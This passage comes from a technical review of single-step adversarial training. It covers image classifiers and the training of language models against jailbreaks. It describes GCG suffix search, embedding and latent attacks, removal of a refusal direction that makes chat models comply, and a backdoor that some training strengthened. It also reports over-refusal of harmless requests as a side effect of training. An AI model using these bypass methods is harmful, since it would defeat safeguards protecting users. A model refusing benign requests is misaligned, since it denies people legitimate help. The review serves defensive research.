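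The number of seeds in step 4 depends on what the tester wants to know. Three runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 63%, by the same calculation that gave 53% for four runs. Lowering that limit to 20% takes 14 runs without a collapse, and lowering it to 10% takes 29. Few groups can run that many. But someone who needs a single robust network only has to test that network thoroughly. Other seeds matter mainly to someone who is recommending a method or planning to retrain.

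Step 5 can change the verdict completely. De Palma and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs:

| ε | N-FGSM | PGD-5 training | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37.76% | 37.32% | 40.14% |
| 16/255 | 7.13% | 18.19% | 21.13% |
| 24/255 | 0.23% | 11.47% | 15.14% |

At 8/255, N-FGSM was as good as five-step training. At 16/255, its 95% confidence interval was ±11.43 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. De Palma and colleagues also saw N-FGSM collapse at large budgets on PreActResNet-18, although *Make Some Noise* had reported no collapse there up to 24/255. On a five-layer network, N-FGSM stayed robust even at 24/255. A result at a large budget may therefore not carry over to another network or training setup.

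Testing one finished network at several budgets is a different check that takes much less compute. Accuracy should fall smoothly as ε grows. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a large network at 4/255 with a two-step attack, and its results show this healthy pattern. Its clean accuracy was 75.9%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.9%, 56.1%, 43.8% and 30.4% at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255.

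### Two cases that pass a PGD test

SSAT does very well on CIFAR-10 in every test except AutoAttack. Its accuracy is 84.80% on clean images, 52.40% under PGD-10 and 51.46% under PGD-50, but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. The 13-point gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack is about twice the largest gap among the 19 ordinary methods. Because five times as many PGD steps barely lower SSAT's accuracy, a tester who used only PGD might wrongly conclude that a stronger attack would lower it little further.

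More seeds wouldn't have helped, because all three runs behaved alike, with a standard deviation of 1.55 points under AutoAttack. CR, another strong attack in the benchmark, gave almost the same result, 38.32%. The benchmark doesn't list the four parts of AutoAttack separately, so it is unclear why PGD fails here. The gradients may be misleading, or the usual loss may be a poor guide for this network and the targeted loss a better one.

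ELLE fails in a different way, and here the seeds do matter. Its standard deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack pointed to two healthy runs and one failed one. If two of the three runs were indeed alike, the averages and standard deviations that Pan and Yao report are enough to reconstruct all three on every test:

| Test | Two healthy runs | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.7% | 88.0% |
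| PGD-10 | 52.7% | 46.7% |
| PGD-20 | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| PGD-50 | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| CR | 47.1% | 25.0% |
| AutoAttack | 47.1% | 3.3% |

The reconstruction is only an estimate, but its results are consistent. The healthy runs have an estimated accuracy of 47.1% under both strong attacks, even though the two calculations use separate data, and the failed run has the inflated clean accuracy that usually accompanies a collapse. The failed run's accuracy keeps dropping as PGD takes more steps, which is a reason to distrust any PGD score that hasn't levelled off. Even under CR, the network's robust accuracy would have appeared to be 25%.

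Averaging over runs can hide failures like this one. The benchmark's published Tiny-ImageNet results omit AAER combined with N-FGSM, and Pan later reported its average score as 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65. With that much variation, it may be that no single run scored near 8.74%.

### ImageNet and larger networks

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 (half the usual budget for CIFAR), one-step training seems to work nearly as well as training with more steps. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with about 29 million weights, for 50 epochs. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4% with one-step training and 47.5% with two-step training. In longer runs, using three steps instead of two added 0.7 points for this network and 0.14 points for one three times as large.

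Other parts of the training recipe mattered much more. Starting from a network already trained on clean images raised robust accuracy from 37.6% to 42.2%, and stronger data augmentation (random alterations such as blending two images) raised it to 47.5%. Using two attack steps instead of one adds 1.1 points but takes about 50% more computation, so someone with a fixed compute budget should try pretraining and stronger augmentation first.

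These results are weak evidence about larger perturbation budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM didn't collapse on ImageNet at 4/255 either, so this setting may just be easy.

The evidence on vision transformers is mixed. These networks cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes tokens. In *Blacksmith*, Salmani, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2023) trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that plain FGSM, random-start FGSM and N-FGSM all collapsed. Two-step PGD sometimes collapsed too. An N-FGSM run at 8/255 collapsed at epoch 8, the same epoch at which the second half of the network suddenly began to amplify the disturbance that an attack causes in the first half.

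Their remedy randomly picks one of two updates for each minibatch. One is ordinary FGSM training of the whole network. The other computes a two-step attack through roughly the first half of the layers and trains only that half, which takes about as long as a full single-step update. This prevented collapse and gave up to 1.5 times the robust accuracy of N-FGSM. Salmani and colleagues say the existing fast methods all fail on transformers, but their experiments don't fully support that claim because they left out GradAlign, which was slower than two-step PGD.

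Teymourian and colleagues found the opposite tendency on small datasets, where their small vision transformer, ViT-Small, was less prone to collapse than the ResNets. The difference may come from the training schedules or network sizes, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

Neither group trained transformers on ImageNet, but others have. Singh and colleagues list two ViT-S networks that had 36.56% and 37.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 after one-step training. A three-step version from another group reached 39.24%. The recipes differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps, but neither one-step network had collapsed.

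## Training language models against embedding and latent attacks

Because tokens are discrete, someone who attacks a language model through its chat window can only add, remove or swap them. The inner maximization therefore becomes a search over combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can choose from about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes to add to a request.

### Searching through tokens

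A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A common way to find one is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a suffix to the request and repeatedly edits that suffix. Each step uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tests several hundred of them, and keeps the one that makes a harmful answer most likely. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, estimate that a single full attack takes hundreds of thousands of model evaluations.

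In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues reduced this computation enough to train with GCG. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of attacked prompts and improves them throughout training, much as FGSM-EP reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. It still takes five GCG steps at a time, which require 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes per prompt.

Embedding and latent attacks avoid this search. Every calculation after a language model's embedding lookup is differentiable, so PGD can perturb the embedding vectors just as it perturbs pixels.

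The perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any text, so the method assumes that resistance to them carries over to real prompts. Adversarial training on images doesn't need this assumption. Even a low loss at the true inner maximum shows only that the model resists small changes to the vectors, and a real jailbreak may lie far outside the perturbation budget. Training can therefore fail because the search misses the worst perturbation or because the resistance doesn't carry over.

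### Early work on text classifiers

In 2016, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained text classifiers against a single Euclidean gradient step on the word embeddings. They normalized the embeddings first so that the model couldn't weaken the attack by enlarging them. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen models do this with hidden activations.

FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, adapted free training to language. It takes K gradient steps on the embeddings, and each backward pass also yields a gradient for the weights. FreeLB averages these K weight gradients and updates the weights once, so each update takes K forward-backward pairs, compared with K + 1 for PGD. Keeping the weights fixed during the attack avoids the out-of-date gradients of free training. However, FreeLB takes about K times as much computation as ordinary training because it updates the weights only once every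 K passes.

These methods mostly aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Using them to make a chat model refuse harmful requests required a different attack and a different loss.

### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses harmful requests x, each paired with a harmful answer ŷ and the same safe answer y, "Sorry, I can't do that." It also uses ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

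Each token i in a request has its own perturbation δᵢ and its own budget:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every token } i .$$

The perturbation of n tokens can have a total length of up to ε√n, so longer prompts allow larger perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings, at 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, they give 0.1 in the main text but 0.3 in their list of CAT settings, so anyone repeating those runs should check the code.

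One update works as follows:

1. Load a minibatch of 64 examples, of which one in eight is a harmful request.
2. For each harmful request, take ten attack steps, δ ← δ + α sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ)), keeping each δᵢ within its budget. Here f is the probability that the model gives an answer.
3. Hold δ fixed and compute the loss given below.
4. Update the weights. Xhonneux and colleagues train only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model's frozen layers.

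The attack in step 2 of CAT is targeted, meaning that it makes one particular harmful answer more likely. An attack on an image classifier usually just lowers the probability of the correct label. The equivalent for a language model would be to make the refusal less likely, but the model might then produce harmless gibberish.

The loss has three parts:

$$-\tfrac12 \log f(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac12 \log f(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f(y_u \mid x_u).$$

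The first term, the toward loss, makes the refusal more likely under attack. The second, the away loss, makes the harmful answer less likely. The third is the utility loss on an ordinary conversation, with prompt x_u and answer y_u. Without it, a model can reduce the first two terms by refusing everything.

The away loss has no lower limit, because the probability of the harmful answer can always get closer to zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training, and that models then stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore reduce the gradient a thousandfold once the toward loss falls below 0.5 or the away loss falls below −5. (The inequality in their formula is reversed. As printed, it would nearly stop learning while the loss was still high.)

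### CAPO: training on a preference

Continuous adversarial preference optimization, or CAPO, replaces these terms with a comparison between the model under attack and the original model without an attack:

$$h = \log\frac{f(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad L = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

Here f₀ is the original model, and h measures how much more strongly the attacked model favors the refusal than the original did. (The paper puts a minus sign in front of the loss, which would push h away from its target.)

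Suppose the original model gives the refusal a log-probability of −2 and the harmful answer −6, and the attack changes these to −4 and −3. Then h = (−4 + 2) − (−3 + 6) = −5. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the loss is 49. The loss would be zero if training changed the two log-probabilities under attack to −1 and −7.

Unlike the away loss, this loss also rises if h goes past its target, so training pushes the model less strongly toward refusing everything. CAPO does not train on ordinary conversations. Lowering β raises the target, which generally makes the model more robust but less useful.

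The attack during training is essential for robustness. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the same preference loss but no perturbation, the success rate of GCG fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Attacking a later layer

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, perturbs a model's hidden activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into lower layers a and upper layers b, as Huang and colleagues had done with image classifiers, and solve

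$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(b(a(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The argument for perturbing activations in language models is that later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a small change there may trigger a failure that is hard to trigger by editing text. The perturbations stand in for prompts that the developers haven't thought of, since nobody expects users to be able to change the activations themselves.

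Casper and colleagues use an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on desirable text. They perturb the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. They chose which layer to perturb by trial and error, settling on layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat and layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier.

Choosing ε is harder than for images because activations have no natural unit and their typical size varies from neuron to neuron. Measuring the perturbation relative to each neuron's usual range gave no clear improvement. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, so that the attack doesn't move them into an irrelevant region. The model can still learn larger activations, because the permitted range grows with them, so logging their size during training would be sensible.

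LAT usually did better than training against embedding attacks, both on clean data and against unfamiliar attacks, but it was less predictable and needed more tuning. In some configurations, both methods strengthened a backdoor that Casper and colleagues had planted in a language model. The researchers did not test the model against jailbreaks.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) made the attack targeted. They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of Llama-2-7B-chat together, with a separate limit on the Euclidean norm of the perturbation at each layer, and optimized the perturbations to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. They perturbed only the prompt's token positions, because the attack and the weight update are optimized for different answers. Their full method also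 uses embedding attacks.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that training with untargeted latent attacks protected the model about as well as training with targeted ones against some jailbreaks, but much less well against others. Targeted LAT was also sensitive to the choice of dataset, layers and budget. To preserve the model's ordinary abilities, they either mixed in normal conversations or penalized changes in its predictions on them, and the penalty generally worked better.

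The same attack helped remove backdoors whose trigger was unknown. Preference training alone had little effect on five backdoored models, but adding the latent attack during training made all five respond far more safely to their triggers.

### Removing the refusal direction

A program can also skip the search for a separate perturbation for each prompt. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the residual stream. To find it, a program averages the activations on harmful and on harmless requests and subtracts one average from the other. If r is this difference, scaled to length 1, then removing the direction from an activation h means computing

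$$h' = h - r\,(r^{\top} h).$$

With r = (1, 0), for example, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). A model modified this way answers many requests it would otherwise refuse.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) trains the model to refuse harmful requests even when an attack removes the activation direction that normally triggers refusal. Training recomputes this direction every four steps from 32 sampled harmful and harmless instructions, which takes a few dozen forward passes and no attack gradients.

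The method needs little compute because it relies on the assumption that jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction. If the direction were not recomputed, training could move refusal elsewhere in the activations, and attacking the old direction would no longer have any effect, much like the training attack on a collapsed image classifier.

Training against one kind of internal attack may not protect against another. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) applied latent adversarial training (LAT) to Llama-2-7B-chat, using untargeted attacks on layer 4. They compared this model with the original and with one trained on embedding attacks, after removing each model's own refusal direction. The LAT model then refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4%, and the model trained on embedding attacks 38.1%.

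Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction. With 520 test requests, the 3.5-point gap between the LAT model and the original could be due to chance, but the gap between the LAT model and the embedding-trained model is far too large for that. In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with roughly half in the other two models. That may be why removing a single direction affected the LAT model so much.

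### What ten attack steps cost

CAT and CAPO take little compute compared with token search, but the standard versions aren't single-step methods. Xhonneux and colleagues use ten attack steps and tried a single step only in a small additional experiment. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses eight steps in its main latent setup.

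In CAPO, each update uses 64 harmful requests. Ten attack steps take 640 forward–backward pairs, and the two answers in the loss take another 128. Over 360 updates, counting forward and backward passes separately, this gives

$$2 \times (128 + 640) \times 360 = 552{,}960 .$$

With one attack step, the total would be

$$2 \times (128 + 64) \times 360 = 138{,}240 .$$

So cutting the attack from ten steps to one reduces the total by only a factor of four, because the passes for the loss remain. CAT would save even less, since most of its minibatch is ordinary conversations that need no attack.

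| Method | Passes to attack one prompt | Passes for the whole run | The same run with one attack step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,570 | 165,632,000 | – |
| CAPO | 20 | 552,960 | 138,240 |
| CAT | 20 | 234,000 | 121,680 |

LAT lies between the two. He, Lin and colleagues estimate that eight attack steps take about two-thirds of its training computation, so using one step would reduce the total by a factor of roughly 2.4.

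R2D2 needs about 300 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT. These ratios overstate the difference in practice because nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, which take less computation than backward passes. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the ratio for CAPO falls to about 200. Forward passes on hundreds of candidate prompts also run efficiently in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as their method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours.

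The ratio also depends on the task. He, Lin and colleagues trained language models as text classifiers, using a version of R2D2 that draws on a pool of stored attacks. An R2D2 update took 5 to 22 times as much computation as a LAT update.

Switching from tokens to vectors therefore saves most of the computation. Going from ten steps to one cuts it by a further factor of two to four, about as much as Wong and colleagues gained on images by replacing PGD-7 with random-start FGSM.

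### A theory of why embedding attacks help

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against attacks on the input. They study a simplified transformer without non-linear functions, whose prompt contains N solved examples of a regression problem followed by a new question. During training, the attack shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. At test time, it shifts the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the error under the test attack is at most of order

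$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4} + \text{constant}.$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, and σ_min is the smallest of them.

The bound falls as ε grows, and Fu and Wang use this to explain why embedding attacks work. The bound is also lower when the singular values are similar in size. With ε = 1, the part of the fraction that depends on them is (81 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 41 for singular values of 3 and 1, and 32/17, or about 1.9, for 2 and 2.

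The explanation has two weaknesses. In the theory's formula for the trained model, ε² appears inside an inverted matrix, so the prediction shrinks towards zero for every question as ε grows. A model whose output never changes resists every attack, like the SVHN networks that gave all images the same label. The equivalent for a chat model would be refusing every request. The theory also covers training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss, as in certified training, so it can't show what happens when a weak search misses the worst case.

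Fu and Wang use the bound to design a regularizer, a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values:

$$L_{\text{CAT}} + 0.5 \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2 .$$

They tested the penalty on six models with ten attack steps, each a fifth of the budget. They measured usefulness by having a larger model compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. On Vicuna-7B, the penalty raised the win rate in these comparisons from 36.7% with plain CAT to 65.1%, but it also raised GCG's success rate from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-2-7B, it lowered GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in usefulness. Llama-3.1-8B became less useful, with its win rate falling from 45.7% to 29.7%. The penalty increased training time by 9% to 36%.

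Fu and Wang also reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A lower weight alone could make a model more useful and slightly less robust, which is what happened to Vicuna. Varying the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect. Plain CAT with an adversarial loss weight of 0.1 would be a fairer baseline.

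### Concentrating on the hardest prompts

CAT gives every harmful request in a minibatch equal weight. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to those with a high loss. Their method, WARDEN, minimizes the worst average loss over all reweightings that stay close to equal weights, where closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For B requests with losses Lᵢ, this becomes

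$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \lambda r + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\Big(\frac1B \sum_i e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big),$$

where r limits how uneven the weights can be and κ keeps the calculation stable. Each request's weight is proportional to exp(Lᵢ/(λ + κ)). If four requests have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, the hardest receives 71% of the weight when λ + κ is 1, and 29% when it is 10.

WARDEN doesn't change the attack and needs no extra passes through the model. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average attack success rate for CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%, while performance on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. On Zephyr-7B, the rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model answered only 47.5% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%, so excessive refusal may explain much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to MixAT, which combines embedding and token attacks.

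This kind of reweighting would be risky with an unreliable attack. If the search stops finding damaging perturbations for some requests, as it would during a collapse, the loss on those requests falls and WARDEN gives them less weight.

### Attacking a smaller copy of the model

He, Lin and colleagues keep the eight steps but reduce the computation in each one. They compute the attack on a pruned copy of the model, then apply the perturbation to the full model for the weight update. They score each neuron in the feed-forward layers by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, and summing the absolute values over a small set of clean examples. They then prune the quarter of neurons with the lowest scores.

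The attack has to transfer from the copy to the full model, and how well it transfers depends heavily on the pruning. The table shows results for Pythia-1.4B, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The last column gives GCG's success rate against the full model after training.

| Neurons removed | How chosen | GCG success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% |
| 25% | activation × gradient | 33% |
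| 25% | at random | 95% |
| 50% | activation × gradient | 89% |
| 75% | activation × gradient | 95% |

GCG succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, so training against an attack from a randomly pruned copy barely helped. Clean accuracy stayed high with random pruning and so didn't reveal the problem. This isn't catastrophic overfitting, since there is no evidence that robustness first appeared and then vanished. But it shows that a language model can complete adversarial training and gain almost no robustness when the attack is poor.

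Removing a quarter of the neurons saved about 20% of the computation per update. He, Lin and colleagues combined this pruning with representation fine-tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a small correction to its activations. Together, they saved 29.6% on average compared with ordinary LAT but reduced robustness. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of GCG rose from 2% to 15%. They estimate that each of the eight attack steps takes about a twelfth of the computation in LAT, so dropping three or four steps would save about as much without a pruned copy of the model. Comparing their method with four-step or five-step LAT would show whether the pruned copy is worth the added complexity.

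## What happens when language models are trained with one step

Training a language model with one attack step instead of ten would cut the computation by a factor of two to four, but this would not be useful if the model then suffered catastrophic overfitting, as image classifiers do. Two groups have published relevant experiments, one on a chat model and one on text classifiers. Neither group reports running a multi-step attack on the embeddings of the one-step model with perturbations no larger than those allowed in training, which would be the most direct test for catastrophic overfitting.

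### One step instead of ten in CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues repeated their CAPO training of Gemma-2B with a single attack step of size ε, the full attack budget, and kept all other settings the same. They then attacked the trained model with GCG. The table also includes a run trained with the same loss but no attack. MMLU tests general knowledge, and the two ARC tests contain school science questions.

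| Training of Gemma-2B | GCG success | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.0% | 38.9% | 71.4% | 41.5% |
| CAPO, ten steps | 17.5% | 37.5% | 68.8% | 37.1% |
| CAPO, one step | 7.5% | 36.4% | 66.8% | 36.5% |
| Same loss, no attack | 67.5% | 38.8% | 80.8% | 52.2% |

One-step training lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points and ten-step training lowered it by 52.5. But Xhonneux and colleagues used only 40 harmful requests, so GCG succeeded 3 times against the one-step model and 7 times against the ten-step model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 points in favor of ten steps to 25 points in favor of one. If the two models were equally robust, a gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time. If the true success rates were 7.5% and 17.5%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 170 requests per model.

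The improvement over the original model is much clearer. GCG succeeded on 28 of the 40 requests before training and 3 after, a reduction with an interval of 43 to 75 percentage points.

Comparing the one-step run with the run without an attack helps to show whether the one-step model collapsed. Once an image classifier collapses, it is in effect undergoing ordinary training. CAPO without an attack is the equivalent here, and it raised both ARC scores by about ten points. One-step training lowered both, so its attack was probably still affecting the model for most of the run.

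The two CAPO runs may differ in perturbation size as well as number of steps. In the ten-step run, each step changes an embedding entry by 0.001, so the total change is at most 0.01. Depending on the scale of the embeddings, this may not reach the edge of the budget. If it doesn't, the one-step model trained on larger perturbations, which could explain its slightly lower ARC scores and perhaps its lower GCG result.

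### What GCG can miss

Misleading gradients could weaken GCG, though less than PGD, because GCG uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replaced GCG's exact gradients with rough predictions made from the model's hidden activations. GCG's success rate changed little, from 49.4% to 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 17.2% to 19.4% on Llama-2-7B. GCG can therefore tolerate inaccurate gradients, although systematically misleading ones might do more harm.

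GCG is also limited because it swaps tokens, and each swap replaces the whole embedding, usually moving it far outside the training budget. Collapsed image classifiers often fail partway along the attack direction, well inside the budget. A language model could have the same weakness at points that don't correspond to any token, which GCG would never test.

Such a weakness might do no direct harm in a model that people can use only through a chat window. But it would mean that the training attack had stopped finding damaging perturbations, so further training would probably not make the model more robust and might even make it less so.

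Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under an embedding attack and the loss under GCG across several versions of Gemma. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models. These experiments used ten-step training as standard, and the correlation might not hold in a collapsed model.

### One-step training of text classifiers

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, tested one-step training more thoroughly. They trained BERT, an older language model often used for classification, on three tasks: judging film reviews (IMDB), sorting news stories by topic (AG News), and deciding whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). For a text with n words and embeddings of length d, each update works as follows:

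1. Recall the perturbation δ′ that the same text received in the previous epoch.
2. Set the starting point to δ⁰ = u · sign(δ′)/√(nd), where each entry has its own random u between 0 and 0.05.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the starting point, and set

$$\delta = \delta^0 + 0.2\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

4. Add δ to the text's embeddings and update the weights.

This resembles FGSM-EP, which also starts from the previous epoch's perturbation, but it keeps only the signs. The attack step has a total length of 0.2 across the whole text, regardless of the text's length. On an average IMDB review of 268 words, that moves each word's embedding by about 0.012. CAPO instead gives every token its own perturbation budget.

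The table shows the percentage of the 800 test texts in each task that the classifiers still labelled correctly under attack. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words and need only the model's outputs, while GBDA uses the model's gradients.

| Task and attack | Ordinary training | Five-step PGD | One step, random start | One step, previous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 24.5% | 26.3% | 67.3% | 70.8% |
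| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 20.3% | 21.3% | 49.8% | 55.1% |
| IMDB, GBDA | 0.4% | – | – | 46.8% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 20.5% | 37.2% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 6.5% | 32.8% | 48.6% | 48.0% |
| AG News, GBDA | 0.4% | – | – | 26.5% |
| QNLI, TextFooler | 5.3% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| QNLI, BERT-Attack | 3.5% | 24.0% | 28.1% | 33.0% |
| QNLI, GBDA | 16.3% | – | – | 42.3% |

One-step training made BERT much more robust on all three tasks and kept clean accuracy within about half a point of ordinary training. The comparison with PGD is less reliable because Yang and colleagues trained their own models for 30 epochs but took the PGD scores from an earlier paper, where models were trained for 10. Both schedules need 60 backward passes per training text, so the comparison is fair on compute, but the one-step models received three times as many weight updates. Training with PGD for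 30 epochs would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of longer training.

### Did the classifiers collapse?

These runs were long enough for a collapse to be plausible. With minibatches of 128, thirty epochs take about 5,900 updates on IMDB's 25,000 training reviews and about 28,000 on AG News. Smaller minibatches would mean more updates. The plain FGSM run on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* collapsed around epoch 13, after roughly 5,000 updates with minibatches of 128. Yang and colleagues evaluated the model from the last epoch, so early stopping could not have hidden a lasting collapse.

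The attack results also show little sign of gradient masking. If masked gradients were protecting the models, GBDA, which uses gradients, should do worse than TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which need only the models' outputs. GBDA did better than both on IMDB and AG News. On QNLI, it did worse than BERT-Attack, leaving 42.3% of texts correctly classified compared with 33.0%. The comparison is only rough because the attacks may change texts in different ways.

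Yang and colleagues also varied the length of the attack step from 0.1 to 1.0. Accuracy under TextFooler was highest at 0.2 and fell considerably at larger values, but even the worst setting was more robust than all the other defences they compared. Accuracy on IMDB declined slightly between 30 and 40 epochs of training, which they attribute to overfitting as the perturbations became too similar. This decline looks more like robust overfitting than a collapse, though they tested only four run lengths. The fall at larger step lengths could mean either that the one-step attack stopped finding damaging perturbations or that the perturbations had become too large for the model to learn from. Multi-step runs at the same budgets would help to distinguish these explanations.

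### What 90% agreement means

Yang and colleagues chose a single step because they concluded that extra steps were redundant. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, single-step and multi-step attacks on BERT produced perturbations that had the same sign in over 90% of their entries.

The figure sounds more reassuring than it is. If two vectors contain only +1s and −1s, and a share a of their entries agree, the cosine between them is

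$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1 .$$

Agreement of 90% therefore corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. BERT's perturbations agreed about as closely as those of the image classifier Pan tracked, which had a cosine of 0.82 at the last checkpoint before it collapsed. The agreement also doesn't show what one-step training does to the loss, because Yang and colleagues measured it on models trained normally or with PGD.

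A second measurement is more useful because it comes from one-step training itself. In consecutive epochs, the perturbations for the same text had the same sign in 77% to 97% of entries. If the gradients were unrelated from one epoch to the next, the agreement would be near 50%. Because the method reuses the earlier signs in its starting point, that baseline rises to about 55% if the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed. The observed agreement was much higher, so the gradients did not become as erratic as they do in a collapsed image classifier.

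A variant of the method gives further evidence that the gradients were stable. Yang and colleagues computed new perturbations only every third epoch and reused them in between, which cut training time by a third. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack fell from 70.8% to 64.0% on IMDB, but only from 62.3% to 60.1% on AG News.

However, stable gradients don't guarantee that the attack works. In the earlier example of a loss that peaks halfway to the edge of the budget, the slope at the clean input could stay the same for many epochs while FGSM overshot the peak every time. Detecting this would require running a multi-step attack on the one-step model and comparing the results.

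Later work on language models by Fu and Wang, and by He, Lin and colleagues, used eight or ten attack steps. No published study appears to have trained a language model against one-step embedding or latent attacks and then tested it for collapse.

### Is the loss nearly linear?

The simplest argument against a collapse is that a language model's loss may be almost linear within a small embedding budget, in which case one step finds nearly the worst perturbation. Results from chat models give reason to doubt this. Ciosek and colleagues attacked the embeddings of harmful requests that the models had refused without an attack:

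| Attack steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 12.6% | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 16.5% | 31.0% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 59.9% | 41.4% |
| 10 | 35.6% | 72.1% | 49.3% |

Ten-step attacks succeeded 2.7 to 2.9 times as often as one-step attacks. If the loss were linear and every attack had the same budget, the extra steps would add nothing. Unequal budgets could explain part of the gap. A small difference in loss can also produce a large difference in success rate, because a slightly stronger attack may be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

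These models had not been adversarially trained against embedding attacks, and such training may make the loss more linear. In the BERT experiments, one-step and multi-step perturbations agreed most closely on the PGD-trained model. But a nearly linear loss at the start of training gives little protection. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's image classifiers also started with well-aligned gradients and still collapsed under single-step training. Pretraining gives the model useful features, but it doesn't guarantee protection either, because later updates can still make the loss more curved.

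### Does a Euclidean budget help?

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) report in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that image classifiers collapse more often when the budget limits the change to each pixel than when it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. CAPO uses a Euclidean budget for each token, which might suggest that it is less prone to collapse.

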